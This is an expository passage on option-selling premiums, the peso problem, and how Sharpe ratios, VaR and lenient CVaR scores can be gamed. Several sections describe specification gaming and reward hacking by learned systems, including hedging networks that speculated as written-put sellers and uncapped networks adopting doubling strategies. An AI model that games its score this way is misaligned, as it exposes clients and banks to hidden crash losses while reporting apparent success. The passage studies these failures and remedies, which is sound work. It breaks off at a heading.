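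Another of Taleb's objections applies to the comparison of the VIX with realised volatility. Average gaps between the two, such as the four points in the older record, make selling look better than it was, because variance swaps pay on squared volatility. Suppose a buyer agrees to volatility of 10% in two successive periods, and the market delivers 4% and then 15%. Realised volatility averages 9.5%, so the buyer appears to have overpaid. But the buyer loses 100 − 16 = 84 in the first period and gains 225 − 100 = 125 in the second, for a profit of 41. Bondarenko's figures avoid this problem because they measure variance payoffs directly.

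Taleb defined tail selling broadly enough to include bank lending, since a bank collects interest until the borrower defaults. He argued that the losses of 2008, which the International Monetary Fund put at more than $5 trillion, would cancel every gain from tail selling in history. But the letter gives no estimate of those gains, which under this definition would include generations of interest on loans.

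Ilmanen replied that he had never recommended selling insurance. He had found that selling it earned positive returns in the long run but suffered sharp losses in bad times, and he was surprised that Taleb had ignored the second finding, which supports buying options. He thought they disagreed because of method, as Taleb had great confidence in prior beliefs that Ilmanen considered plausible but unproven. Ilmanen also defended the theory that investors demand higher returns from assets that do badly in bad times. Taleb had argued in earlier work that investors like small, steady gains with a rare disaster, which would make options too cheap.

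Dew-Becker and Giglio's later data partly address the complaint about 1987. Their data on traded options begin in August 1987, two months before the crash, and put buyers still did badly over the period to 2005. But the puts they studied most closely had strikes 5% below the market, only about one standard deviation away. Taleb agreed that options near the market price were expensive and had once made a business of selling them. The dispute is about options with strikes much further from the market price, and a few decades of prices provide almost no evidence about those.

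### The peso problem

Economists call this difficulty the peso problem. In the early 1970s Mexico held its exchange rate fixed against the dollar, yet peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. The extra interest looked like free money until Mexico devalued in 1976, which made it clear that depositors had been paid for bearing the risk of devaluation. An average return taken from the years before a disaster overstates what an investor can expect.

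The seller who gains 1 in most months and loses L in one month out of 100, on average, can expect 2.4 losses over twenty years. To show how large the error can be, the table gives the average monthly gain that a researcher would measure for each number of losses.

| Losses in 20 years | Probability | Measured mean, L = 60 | Measured mean, L = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.75 | 0.58 |
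| 2 | 26% | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.24 | −0.25 |
| 4 or more | 22% | −0.02 or less | −0.67 or less |

The two strategies have true means of 0.39 and zero. In the 57% of histories with two losses or fewer, both look better than they are, so the seller who only breaks even on average appears to make money.

If the chance of a loss were known to be exactly 1% a month, the first loss would be enough to tell L = 60 from L = 99, because its size would identify the strategy. The chance of having seen a loss reaches 50% after about six years and 95% after about 25 years.

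Nobody knows the chance of a crash. A seller with L = 60 makes money if it is 1% a month and only breaks even if it is 1.64%. Under Lo's formula for rare events, it would take about 970 months of data, or 81 years, for that gap of 0.64 percentage points to equal two standard errors. Even then, about half of all histories that long would show a gap smaller than two standard errors.

The calculation also assumes that nothing changes for 81 years, but the premium on index puts seems to have changed after about 25 years of data. Real options are easier to study than this example because their prices move every day. Dew-Becker and Giglio could also subtract the synthetic put's return, which removes most of the noise. Subtracting it helps with ordinary market falls but much less with a crash unlike any in the record. They acknowledge that investors may fear a disaster that has not yet happened,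 in which the synthetic put would perform worse.

Aboussalah's estimate of the premium depends heavily on which past returns are used. If an investor relies on monthly share returns from 1990 to 2026, the average VIX quote is 60% higher than standard preferences can justify. Matching the variance of daily returns in the same years cuts the gap to 17%. Using a century of returns, including the crash of 1929 and the Depression, cuts it to 13%, which is not statistically significant. Much of what looked like a premium could therefore be a fair price for the risk of disasters like those before 1990.

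A single crisis can dominate even a fairly long sample. *The Reconfiguration Premium* (2026) uses an unusual measure, the gap between one-month implied variance and the variance of individual shares over a year. The fifteen months from October 2008 to December 2009 account for 46% of that gap's total squared deviation from its average. Ending the sample in September 2008 would have made the gap's variability look very different.

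### Crash-prone carry

The evidence for currency carry is older and less settled. Ilmanen's survey found positive long-run returns, and the data of Brunnermeier and colleagues end in 2006, before many carry trades lost heavily in the 2008 crisis. The peso problem is especially severe for carry. In November 2007, interest rates were 6.22 percentage points a year higher in Australia than in Japan. At that gap, a 30% fall in the Australian dollar against the yen would wipe out almost five years of carry.

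The 2023 review cites a more recent study of options, published in 2021 by Dew-Becker, Giglio and Bryan Kelly, that found large premiums for sellers of realised volatility in currencies, bonds and commodities. Selling volatility is a different trade from carry, so the study does not show what carry pays today. The decline in the index option premium doesn't show this either, because the explanation for it depends on option dealers' positions and hedging costs, which have no direct counterpart in borrowing yen to lend Australian dollars.

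### Training on the old premium

An optimiser trained on option prices from 1996 to 2010 would correctly learn that selling index puts paid well in those years. If it then traded in 2026, it would take on a similar crash risk but might earn nothing for it beyond the return on shares. Its results could still look good until the market fell.

Returns on stock-picking strategies have also fallen. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) examined strategies from academic journals and found that average returns among large companies after 2005 were about 85% lower than returns among all companies up to 2005. Part of the gap comes from leaving out small companies, and the rest from a general fall in returns over time, which affected even strategies that nobody had yet published. Dew-Becker and Giglio, quoted by Harbourfront Technologies, describe the lost option premium as another trading strategy that decayed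 after publication in journals.

Adding recent data to the training set only partly solves the problem. If the seller's information ratio was 0.6 until May 2012 and −0.09 from then until 2022, the average over the whole period is about 0.4. An optimiser that weights every year equally would therefore still sell puts, even though the later years no longer show a premium. Training only on the years since 2012 avoids this, but leaves little more than a decade of data and very few crashes to learn from.

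## How a strategy can raise its score without earning anything

A trading system can raise its score by selling crash risk, even in a market where options pay no excess premium. It gives up some large gains and accepts some larger losses in exchange for better returns in ordinary years. This raises the usual scores whether or not it helps the investor.

### What counts as gaming a score

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of the problem. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

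"Reward hacking" is another name for specification gaming. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace it to two overlapping causes: a flawed score and a badly built training environment. Trading systems can have both problems. The Sharpe ratio is a flawed score, as the calculations below show, and in a simulated market that never crashes, even a perfect score would favour selling puts.

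Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy and a true objective are hackable over a set of policies, meaning rules of behaviour, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. The earlier worked example meets this definition when the proxy is average profit in a history without a crash. Switching from the forecasting rule to the tail seller with L = 150 raises the proxy from 0.5 to 1 a month and lowers the true average from 0.5 to −0.51.

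Some proxies look safe. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that earns 1 point of true reward for each room it cleans: attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but earns less true reward. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while earning less true reward.

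But that safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads. It then averages half a point on both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans the kitchen, it gets nothing on the proxy and a full point on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy and halves the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy can be hacked in this way. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two scores is the same for every policy. A policy's expected score is the reward for each action in each situation, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, then added up. One can therefore picture policies as points on a map and each score as a flat sheet above it. Unless both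 sheets tilt in the same direction or one is level, some step on the map goes up one sheet and down the other.

Considering only policies that already score well does not help, because the system can still make small changes in every direction. Limiting it to a short list of policies can help, because any finite list of policies that behave differently always has some useful proxy that is unhackable without being a copy of the true objective. A firm that lets its system choose among five fixed strategies therefore has a chance of finding a safe score, but it still has to work out which score that is. This result does not apply to a system that can hold any quantity of any option, because its possible policies do not form a finite list.

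The theorem covers only settings with finitely many situations and actions. Even there, a hackable proxy may never be hacked, because the optimiser may not find the harmful policy. The theorem also assumes that rewards add up step by step. The Sharpe ratio divides an average by a standard deviation taken over the whole record, so the theorem does not apply to it, and its hackability has to be shown separately.

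### Trading good years for a better ratio

In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) began with an imaginary analyst who always knows which half of the firms in an industry will do better over the coming year, buys those and bets against the rest. On American data for 1981 to 1999, this analyst never has a losing year. The average gain among utilities is 49% a year, yet the Sharpe ratio is only 2.54.

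Most of the reduction in the Sharpe ratio comes from the best year. The gain was 122% in 1999 and between 34% and 60% in every other year, and the standard deviation counts an unusually large gain as risk. If the analyst had given away the part of the 1999 gain above 60%, the average gain would have fallen to 45%, but the Sharpe ratio would have risen to about 5.8.

Real managers have a better choice than giving large gains away. They can sell them, by writing call options, and use the money to improve ordinary years. They can also raise money by selling puts. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out the best combination. Suppose the market can end the year in any of several states, each with a real probability p and a risk-neutral probability q. Among all payoffs with a given mean, the one with the highest Sharpe ratio pays, in each state,

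x* = mean + g(1 − q/p),

where x* is the return above the risk-free rate and g is a positive constant. The highest possible Sharpe ratio, squared, is

S² = (sum of q²/p over all states) − 1.

For a fixed mean, the payoff with the lowest variance has the highest Sharpe ratio. Minimising the variance, subject to that mean and to the market price of the payoff, gives x* = a − g(q/p) in every state, where a and g are constants. The real average of x* must equal the chosen mean, so a equals the mean plus g. The average weighted by q must be zero, because an excess return costs nothing at market prices, so g equals the mean divided by S².

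The ratio q/p equals the marginal utility M from the theory of the premium, divided by its average, so it is high in states where investors pay most for an extra dollar. The formula therefore puts the largest losses in those states.

A market with three states shows the exchange. All returns in the table are percentages above the risk-free rate.

| State | Real probability p | Risk-neutral probability q | Index | Highest-Sharpe payoff |
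|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 25% | 10% | +36 | +24 |
| Ordinary year | 50% | 40% | +6 | +14 |
| Slump | 25% | 50% | −12 | −16 |

Both payoffs average 9. The standard deviation falls from 17.2 to 15, so the Sharpe ratio rises from 0.52 to 0.60. This is the maximum possible, the square root of 0.1²/0.25 + 0.4²/0.5 + 0.5²/0.25 − 1 = 0.36. The manager has sold 12 points of payoff in the boom and 4 in the slump, and bought 8 in the ordinary year. At market prices the sales cover the purchase, since 0.1 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 0.4 × 8.

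An investor who values money in each state as the market does was already right to hold the index, and a very small trade of this kind makes no difference to them. The full trade raises the Sharpe ratio but makes the investor slightly worse off, because each further point lost in the slump hurts more than the one before.

### An index fund with a few options added

Goetzmann and colleagues then applied the formula to a more realistic market. The index has an expected return of 15% a year and volatility of 15%, the interest rate is 5%, and the manager reports once a year. Every option trades at its Black-Scholes value, so sellers receive no extra premium.

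| Portfolio, per unit of the index | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Index alone | 0.631 |
| Index, with 0.843 calls sold | 0.731 |
| Index, with 0.77 calls and 2.58 puts sold | 0.743 |
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.748 |

With the index starting at 1, the single call has a strike of about 1.01. In the third portfolio, the calls have a strike of 1.12 and the puts a strike of 0.88. One option contract gives 86% of the possible improvement and two give 96%, so a manager does not need exotic products. Selling calls also amounts to selling crash protection, because holding the index and selling a call has the same payoff as holding cash and selling a put. Goetzmann and colleagues note that selling 5.36 puts per unit of the index, instead of the 0.843 calls, gives the same ratio of 0.731.

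Nobody in this example has skill or trades at a favorable price. Yet an index with the same volatility would need to return almost 2 percentage points more each year to reach a ratio of 0.748. Goetzmann and colleagues call this outperformance "apparent" because the strategy does not actually outperform.

On the same assumptions, the third portfolio's expected return above interest is about 8.5 cents per unit, against 11.1 cents for the index. Borrowing can close the gap without changing the Sharpe ratio. The next table shows what a client would receive from a fund that borrows enough to match the index's expected return.

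| Index return over the year | Return of the fund |
|---|---|
| +30% | +26% |
| +20% | +23% |
| +10% | +18% |
| 0% | +5% |
| −10% | −8% |
| −20% | −48% |
| −30% | −95% |

The fund beats the index in about two years out of three. It does so even in a year when the index falls by 10%, which a client could easily mistake for evidence that the fund is safe. In this model the index falls by more than 20% in fewer than 1% of years, so a client might hold the fund for decades without experiencing a year like those in the bottom two rows.

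Alpha has the same weakness, because the CAPM also uses only averages, variances and covariances. By Goetzmann and colleagues' formula, the payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio in this market would have an alpha of about 3.2 percentage points a year when scaled to the index's expected return. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that option sellers earn alpha. Dew-Becker and Giglio's comparison of traded puts with synthetic ones is less exposed to the problem, since both have similar payoffs.

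### How much the ratio can mislead

The size of the effect depends heavily on how often the manager reports. Over one month instead of one year, the Sharpe ratio in the same market can be raised only from 0.192 to 0.194. Most investors compute Sharpe ratios from monthly returns, so this mechanism poses little danger to them if crashes appear in the record as often as they really occur. The greater danger in monthly data is a record that happens to contain no crash, as Goetzmann and colleagues also point out.

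Maximising the Sharpe ratio leads to unlimited crash risk in some markets but not in others. In the Black-Scholes market, q/p keeps rising as the index falls, so the formula calls for ever larger losses. Goetzmann and colleagues also tried a log-Laplace distribution, in which q/p stops rising below a certain index level, so the best payoff has a floor as well as a cap. The strategy a Sharpe-maximising system learns therefore depends on how the market prices deep crashes, and a system trained where insurance against them is expensive will sell more of it.

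A manager can also raise the Sharpe ratio without options, by changing the amount borrowed partway through a reporting period. Suppose a manager is 40% of the way through the period, has had volatility of 15% so far, and can achieve a ratio of 0.6 for the rest of it. If the average excess return so far is 2% a year, the formula in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* gives a target of about 30% a year for the remaining time. If it is 14%, the target falls to about 8%. After a loss, borrowing as much as possible maximizes the ratio.

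The logic is that large later gains can raise a ratio already lowered by a poor start, while a good start is worth protecting from further variation. A learned strategy could discover the same rule if it is rewarded at the end of each simulated year and can see its own results so far. It would then take more risk after losses, when the client may be least able to bear it, even though nothing about the market had changed to justify the increase.

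### Losses beyond a VaR limit

Some firms try to contain such behaviour by limiting VaR as well. A strategy that sells crash risk can stay within that limit and can even lower its VaR. Suppose a trading book gains 1 in 97% of months, loses 8 in 2.5% and loses 10 in the remaining 0.5%. Its 99% VaR is 8, because it loses more than that in only 0.5% of months. The trader then sells an option that pays its buyer 100 in the months when the book loses 10, and nothing otherwise. The option's price is 0.5, its expected payout.

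| | Original book | One option sold | Ten options sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of months | +1 | +1.5 | +6 |
| 2.5% of months | −8 | −7.5 | −3 |
| 0.5% of months | −10 | −109.5 | −1,005 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 99% VaR | 8 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 99% CVaR | 9 | 58.5 | 504 |

The seller collects the premium every month, including the month that sets the VaR, but pays out only within the 1% of cases that VaR excludes. Each option sold therefore lowers the reported risk at any positive price, even one far too low to cover the expected payout. A system with a VaR limit of 8 could sell ten options and use the extra room under the limit to enlarge its ordinary positions. CVaR reflects the change when the calculation includes the 0.5% case.

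The trader in this example deliberately exploits the limit, but an investor with no such intention would end up in a similar position. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro studied an investor who wants to make the best use of their wealth and must keep it above a floor with a stated probability, say 99%. They found that the investor does best by behaving in good outcomes much as if there were no limit, buying enough protection against moderately bad outcomes to finish exactly at the floor, and buying none against the worst 1%.

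The limit allows the investor to ignore exactly 1% of cases, and the investor leaves the worst outcomes uncovered because they cost the most to insure against. Basak and Shapiro show that the resulting position is equivalent to full portfolio insurance plus the sale of binary options that pay out only in the worst outcomes. Investors with quite different preferences and wealth all leave the same outcomes uncovered, so a market full of them would be exposed to the same events.

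They also proved that, for a standard family of preferences, expected losses in the worst cases are at least as large under the VaR limit as with no limit. Insuring against moderate losses costs more than the investor saves on insurance against the worst ones, so less wealth is left when a crash comes.

Basak and Shapiro designed an alternative rule that limits the expected loss instead of its probability. In many realistic cases, losses in the worst outcomes were two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under this alternative, but only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. In this model, the VaR limit is therefore mostly useless against extreme losses and only slightly harmful. The table above of options sold shows a much larger effect because that trader cares only about the score, whereas Basak and Shapiro's investor still dislikes losing money in a crash. A learned strategy trained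 on profit with a VaR limit is more like the trader.

The model in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* also assumes that prices move continuously. A later paper, *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, allows sudden jumps. In that model the investor moves towards full insurance, which eases the problem, but an investor who underestimates the jumps will fail to keep within the VaR limit. Danielsson and Zhou conclude that a firm can also easily understate its VaR on purpose without breaking any rule.

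### Whether the designer is to blame

One reply to the accusation of gaming is that the system did exactly what its designers asked, and researchers who study gaming largely agree. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a badly specified task rather than a faulty learning algorithm, and note that someone who is only testing algorithms may welcome a clever loophole as a sign of ability.

Dharna and colleagues make a similar judgement about NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Success is so rare that a program rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so researchers commonly train programs on the game's points instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed near the entrance killing monsters, and they had no information that anyone wanted something else.

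Designers of trading systems have the opposite problem because the rare event in their data is a disaster. They use monthly returns for the same reason the NetHack researchers used points.

The reply is right that a learned strategy is not to blame. The word "gaming" suggests cheating, and a fund manager who sells puts to impress clients, knowing that they want something safer, may well be cheating. But a learned strategy has no information about the clients' wishes beyond its score. The client still loses 95% in the last row of the fund's table, whoever is at fault. Because the strategy has only its score to go on, the places to make repairs are the score, the training data and the list of permitted trades.

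Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most recorded cases of reward hacking were harmless and that designers could usually fix the objective. They also argue that the danger grows with competence, since simple or random behaviour seldom scores well in a disastrous way. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. In trading, a crude optimiser that can hold only shares might never find the pattern of purchases that imitates a written put, while a better one with the same scoring rule might. Upgrading the optimiser can therefore make a tolerable scoring rule harmful, and a designer who tested only the old version would have no warning.

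Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, restricting a system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces useful results. Their model concerns systems far more powerful than a trading program, so it only loosely supports limits on instruments and borrowing. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also supports such limits, since it rules out safe proxies unless the set of policies is restricted.

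Blaming the designer also assumes that a sound design exists, which may not be true for pay. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* shows that managers with no skill can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance and capture a sizable share of the fees intended for skilled managers, even if the firm postpones payment, claws back bonuses or penalizes poor results. The paper also notes that some performance measures, unlike pay schemes, are immune to manipulation. A designer who trains a system on the Sharpe ratio could therefore have chosen a better measure, but a firm that pays an outside manager by results cannot remove the problem by rewriting the contract.

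### Whether an investor could want the ratio itself

Another reply is that some investors want a high Sharpe ratio for its own sake. If that is all they want, a system that sells crash risk to raise the ratio is serving their purpose. A foundation with large reserves and a fixed annual budget might come close to this, because it might care most about ordinary years. In the three-state market, it could reasonably choose +14 over +6 in an ordinary year and accept less in a boom and a slightly worse result in a slump. The same trade would be gaming if a system made it for an investor who needed money most in a slump.

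Maximising a Sharpe ratio can require a fund to throw away money, which few people who ask for a high ratio would want. Goetzmann and colleagues consider a fund with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.6. If investors judge it on monthly returns, it can raise its ratio by throwing away whatever it earns beyond 1.54 standard deviations above its average, which loses 5% of its returns. If they judge it on annual returns, it maximises its ratio by throwing away everything above a level 1.14 standard deviations *below* its average, which would waste more than 60% of its mean return.

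Such investors usually want a good average return without too much variation, and the Sharpe ratio is a reasonable guide to that among ordinary portfolios of shares and bonds. It becomes unreliable when someone can choose the shape of the returns to raise it. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) observe in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* that judging an agent by a measure gives the agent an incentive to game it. An investor can prefer whichever of two index funds has the higher ratio and still be badly served by a system trained to maximise the ratio over a million simulated years.

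Whether a preference is sincere also depends on what the investor knows. In 1998 Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas, boasted the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* cites a 2002 *Wall Street Journal* report on one of the fund's clients, the Art Institute of Chicago. Museum officials recalled hearing that the fund could make 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, and could lose money only if the stocks behind its options fell by more than 30%. This fairly describes selling puts, but the 30% threshold sounded like a safety feature. The museum lost nearly $43 million, and Goetzmann and colleagues suggest it might have avoided the loss had it known how the fund achieved its ratio.

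## An experiment: hedging systems that learned to speculate

People can disagree about whether an investor wants a high Sharpe ratio, but a bank that asks a program to hedge an option wants less risk, so a program that speculates instead has clearly failed at its task. In 2024, four researchers in Montreal found that a single number in the score could determine whether a program hedged or speculated.

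### Delta hedging and deep hedging

Suppose a bank sells a call on an index with a strike of 100. If the index finishes at 110, the bank owes 10, so it protects itself by holding some of the index. In delta hedging, it holds an amount equal to the option's delta, which is about a half when the index is near the strike. It adjusts the holding as delta changes. Because the bank trades at most once a day and volatility changes, the hedge doesn't offset the option exactly.

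Deep hedging, which Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood introduced in 2019, replaces the formula with a neural network, a flexible function with thousands of adjustable numbers. Each simulated day, the network receives inputs such as the index level, its volatility and the time left, and returns a holding. At expiry, the program calculates the hedging error, which is what the bank owes minus what the hedging portfolio is worth. It repeats this for many simulated price paths and computes a risk measure over all the errors. It then adjusts the network to lower that measure, without requiring the holdings to follow delta.

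The risk measure is often CVaR, which requires the designer to choose a level. At 95%, CVaR is the average of the worst 5% of errors, and at 1% it is the average of the worst 99%.

### Eight networks and one option

In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained a network at each of eight levels. They simulated the market with a GARCH model, in which large moves raise volatility and falls raise it more than gains do. They fitted the model to daily S&P 500 returns from January 2016 to December 2020, which gave an average return of 0.06% a day, or about 15% a year.

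The bank had sold a call with 63 trading days to run. The index started at the strike price of 100, and the option's price was 3.16. Each network trained on 400,000 simulated paths and could borrow up to 100 to buy the index. The researchers then tested it on 100,000 new paths.

To see what the networks had added to ordinary hedging, François and colleagues subtracted the delta hedge from each network's holdings. The remainder is an overlay, a trading strategy that needs no starting capital. In the table, a negative CVaR means the overlay made money on average even in the worst cases, which are the ones CVaR counts. R² is the share of the variation in a network's holdings that a straight-line relation with delta explains.

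| CVaR level in the score | Overlay's average profit | Overlay's CVaR | R² with delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.37 | −1.31 | 0.003 |
| 20% | 1.37 | −0.81 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| 85% | −0.04 | 1.21 | 0.773 |
| 90% | −0.23 | 1.60 | 0.816 |
| 95% | −0.37 | 2.12 | 0.808 |

At levels of 50% and below, the holdings were almost unrelated to delta. The overlay earned 43% of the option's price on average, with a fat left tail, meaning a substantial chance of very large losses. At 85% and above, the networks followed delta fairly closely and the speculative profit disappeared. They also hedged slightly better than the formula, with a 95% CVaR of 3.10 against the formula's 3.22. The researchers tested no level between 50% and 85%, so the level at which speculation stops is unknown.

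### Why a low level rewards gains

CVaR at the 1% level is the average loss over the worst 99% of outcomes, which is almost the ordinary average loss. A network that minimises it therefore comes close to maximising expected profit, with hardly any regard for risk.

Suppose a bank has a perfect hedge, with zero error in every case, and could add an overlay that gains 2 in 90% of cases and loses 10 in the rest. At the 1% level, the overlay lowers CVaR from zero to −0.79, which is a better score. At 50%, CVaR is 0.4 because the worst half of cases includes every loss but fewer of the gains. At 95%, it is 10. The overlay scores better than the perfect hedge only at levels below 40%.

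The "statistical arbitrage" in the paper's title can lose money, unlike an ordinary arbitrage. François and colleagues define it relative to a risk measure, as a strategy that needs no starting capital and is less risky under that measure than doing nothing. The overlay in the example is a statistical arbitrage at the 20% level but not at the 50% level, although its payoffs are the same.

Horikawa and Nakagawa had argued that in a complete market, where trading can replicate every option exactly, the gap between deep hedging and delta hedging is a statistical arbitrage whenever such an arbitrage exists. The Montreal researchers found the same in a market where replication is imperfect, but only at low levels. At the 50% level, the overlay narrowly missed the definition, with a CVaR of 0.07. The researchers still regarded it as speculation because it earned as much as the others.

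### A written put made from shares

In the published figures, the average profits of all five overlays at 50% and below lie between 1.370 and 1.372, so the speculating networks had probably found the same strategy. Most likely, they held as much of the index as the borrowing cap allowed. With 3.16 from selling the option and 100 of borrowed money, they could have bought 1.03 units at the start.

Holding the index and selling a call has the same payoff as writing a put, so the bank would make a fixed gain if the index finished above 100 and bear the whole fall if it finished below. The networks' CVaR scores fit this payoff well. A position that gains at most 3.25, and averages 1.32 less than that, would reproduce all five scores to within 0.03.

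The overlay would hold 1.03 units minus delta, or about 0.9 units when a fall has taken delta down to 0.1, and about 0.1 units when a rise has taken delta up to 0.9. It would therefore buy as the price falls and sell as it rises, as Lo's hypothetical fund did to imitate a written put using only shares and cash. If this reading is right, the networks in effect became put sellers, though they could trade only the index.

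The borrowing cap kept the speculation from growing further. François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing Deep Hedging of Options with Implied Volatility Surface Feedback Information* that networks without a cap tended to adopt doubling strategies, buying far more of the index after each loss until they had recovered their losses. Doubling is an extreme form of tail selling. A gambler who bets 1 on a fair coin toss and doubles the stake after each loss, stopping at the first win or after seven tosses, gains 1 with probability 127/128 and otherwise loses 127.

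The scores in that study were all strict: squared error, a version of squared error that counts only losses, and CVaR at 95% and 99%. But even a strict score cannot penalise a loss that never appears in training. If a network could double its bet every day for 63 days, a losing streak lasting all 63 days would be far too rare to appear among 400,000 paths.

### A real premium and a failed hedge

Those who see tail selling as earning a fair premium can point out that the profit in the main experiment was real. The simulated index returned far more than the interest rate, and the overlays earned 1.37 on average on paths the networks had not trained on. The test included no crashes that the training data lacked. An investor who wanted exposure to shares might have been content with the result.

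However, the bank had asked for a hedge and ended up exposed to falls in the index. So a score can fail its purpose even when the premium is real and the data are complete. The experiment separates this problem from another that is easily confused with it in real markets, where a strategy may also look profitable because a crash has not happened yet.

The premium was also a reward for holding shares, which the bank could have earned more simply by buying an index fund. It was certain only inside the simulator. If share returns have a volatility of about 18% a year, five years of data leave a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points on the average yearly return, so the true average could be far below 15%. The model's daily shocks also follow a normal distribution, which makes a sudden crash in a calm market almost impossible, so real losses could be worse than the simulated ones.

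### Removing the profit before training

In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) at J.P. Morgan and Imperial College London warn that a model trained on the S&P 500 and its options from 2015 to 2021 may infer that buying calls is a winning strategy. They accept that selling puts is profitable on average for a trader who can withstand an occasional large loss, but they argue that a hedge should not depend on how large that profit is or how long it lasts.

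Their remedy is to remove the drift (the expected profit from holding each instrument) before training the hedge. A second 2021 paper, also called *Deep Hedging*, gives the fullest version of this method.

1. Build a market simulator from historical data.
2. Train a network that has nothing to hedge. Any position it takes is a bet on profits that the simulator offers.
3. Reweight the simulated paths, giving less weight to those where the bet made money and more to those where it lost. In the main version, a path on which the bet gains G receives a weight proportional to e^(−λG), where λ measures aversion to risk.
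4. Check that, under the new weights, no instrument has an expected profit larger than the cost of trading it.
5. Train the hedging network on the reweighted paths.

The weights work because they are proportional to marginal utility. When the bet in step 2 is at its best size, its gains multiplied by marginal utility average zero, so there is no expected profit on the reweighted paths.

For the seller who gains 1 unit in 99% of months and loses 60 units in the other 1%, the method raises the probability of a crash from 1% to the risk-neutral 1.64%. Selling crash protection has zero expected profit under those weights, so training with them would not reward a network for selling it to make a profit.

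Reweighting can correct for a premium that looks too generous, but it cannot add a crash to a simulator that never produces one. In such a simulator, selling crash protection makes money on every path. Buehler and colleagues prove that step 2 then has no solution, because a larger bet is always better.

They also show that, with this utility function and no trading costs, the hedge learned on the original paths is the sum of the hedge learned on the reweighted paths and the bet from step 2, which is the same whatever option the bank has sold.

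They tested the method on two simulators. The first, fitted to the EURO STOXX 50 index of large eurozone companies, produced 100,000 paths of index and option prices. After reweighting, the expected profit on every put and call was within trading costs. When a new network searched for profitable bets, its gains were centred tightly on zero, but this test used doubled trading costs, which made it easier to pass.

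The second simulator was a neural network. The bank had sold a digital call, which pays a fixed sum if the index finishes above the strike. The hedge trained on reweighted paths had fewer extreme results than the ordinary hedge. Subtracting the bet from the ordinary hedge made the two distributions of results match, as the theory predicts. The researchers then shifted the path probabilities slightly against the bet. The ordinary hedge performed much worse, while the hedge trained on reweighted paths hardly changed.

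François and colleagues doubt that removing statistical arbitrage is enough, because their network at the 50% level speculated with an overlay that did not formally qualify as statistical arbitrage. They did not test this by training a network on reweighted paths. The doubt seems better founded for a method that removes only what a particular risk measure counts as arbitrage. In their second paper, Buehler and colleagues aim to leave no strategy with a positive expected profit, which would rule out an overlay that earns 1.37 on average.

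### Changing the score instead

François and colleagues recommend a stricter risk measure. They also suggest a score that gives no credit for gains, though this reduces profit somewhat. *Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging* (2026) proposes rewarding a network for matching the option's payoff, with an objective based on the probability of a shortfall. Like VaR, a score that counted only this probability would ignore the size of the shortfall.

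Strict CVaR levels make training harder because they use so little of the data. In a batch of 1,000 paths, training uses only 50 at the 95% level and 10 at the 99% level. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) addresses this by fitting a curve to all losses beyond a lower threshold and extending it to estimate the extreme ones. Networks trained this way hedged much as others did in normal conditions and lost less in extreme scenarios. The accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the curve fits, and when a statistical test rejects every threshold, the method uses ordinary CVaR instead.

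In *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025), the Montreal group of François, Gauthier and colleagues looked for speculation again in a more detailed market. They simulated S&P 500 returns together with option prices across strikes and expiry dates, using a model fitted to data from 1996 to 2020. The bank had sold a straddle, and the networks could hedge it with the index and a longer-dated call. The networks were scored on the two kinds of squared error and on CVaR at 95%, each with an added penalty for falling too far behind the straddle's value during the hedge.

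This time the researchers found no speculative layer. They compared the networks with delta-gamma hedging, which also offsets changes in delta. The overlay's CVaR was about 1.7 without trading costs and positive at every cost level, and its profits were centred on zero or below. The networks' option holdings were almost uncorrelated with the premium on the option they were trading. The networks also hedged much better than delta-gamma hedging, with a CVaR of 0.51 against 1.93.

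The study included no low CVaR levels, so it supports the earlier finding about strict scores but does not test the one about lenient scores. The variance risk premium may still have influenced the networks' trades. In the early weeks, they bought less of the hedging option than delta-gamma hedging would have required, which François and colleagues attribute partly to the cost of that premium.

### A test on real option prices

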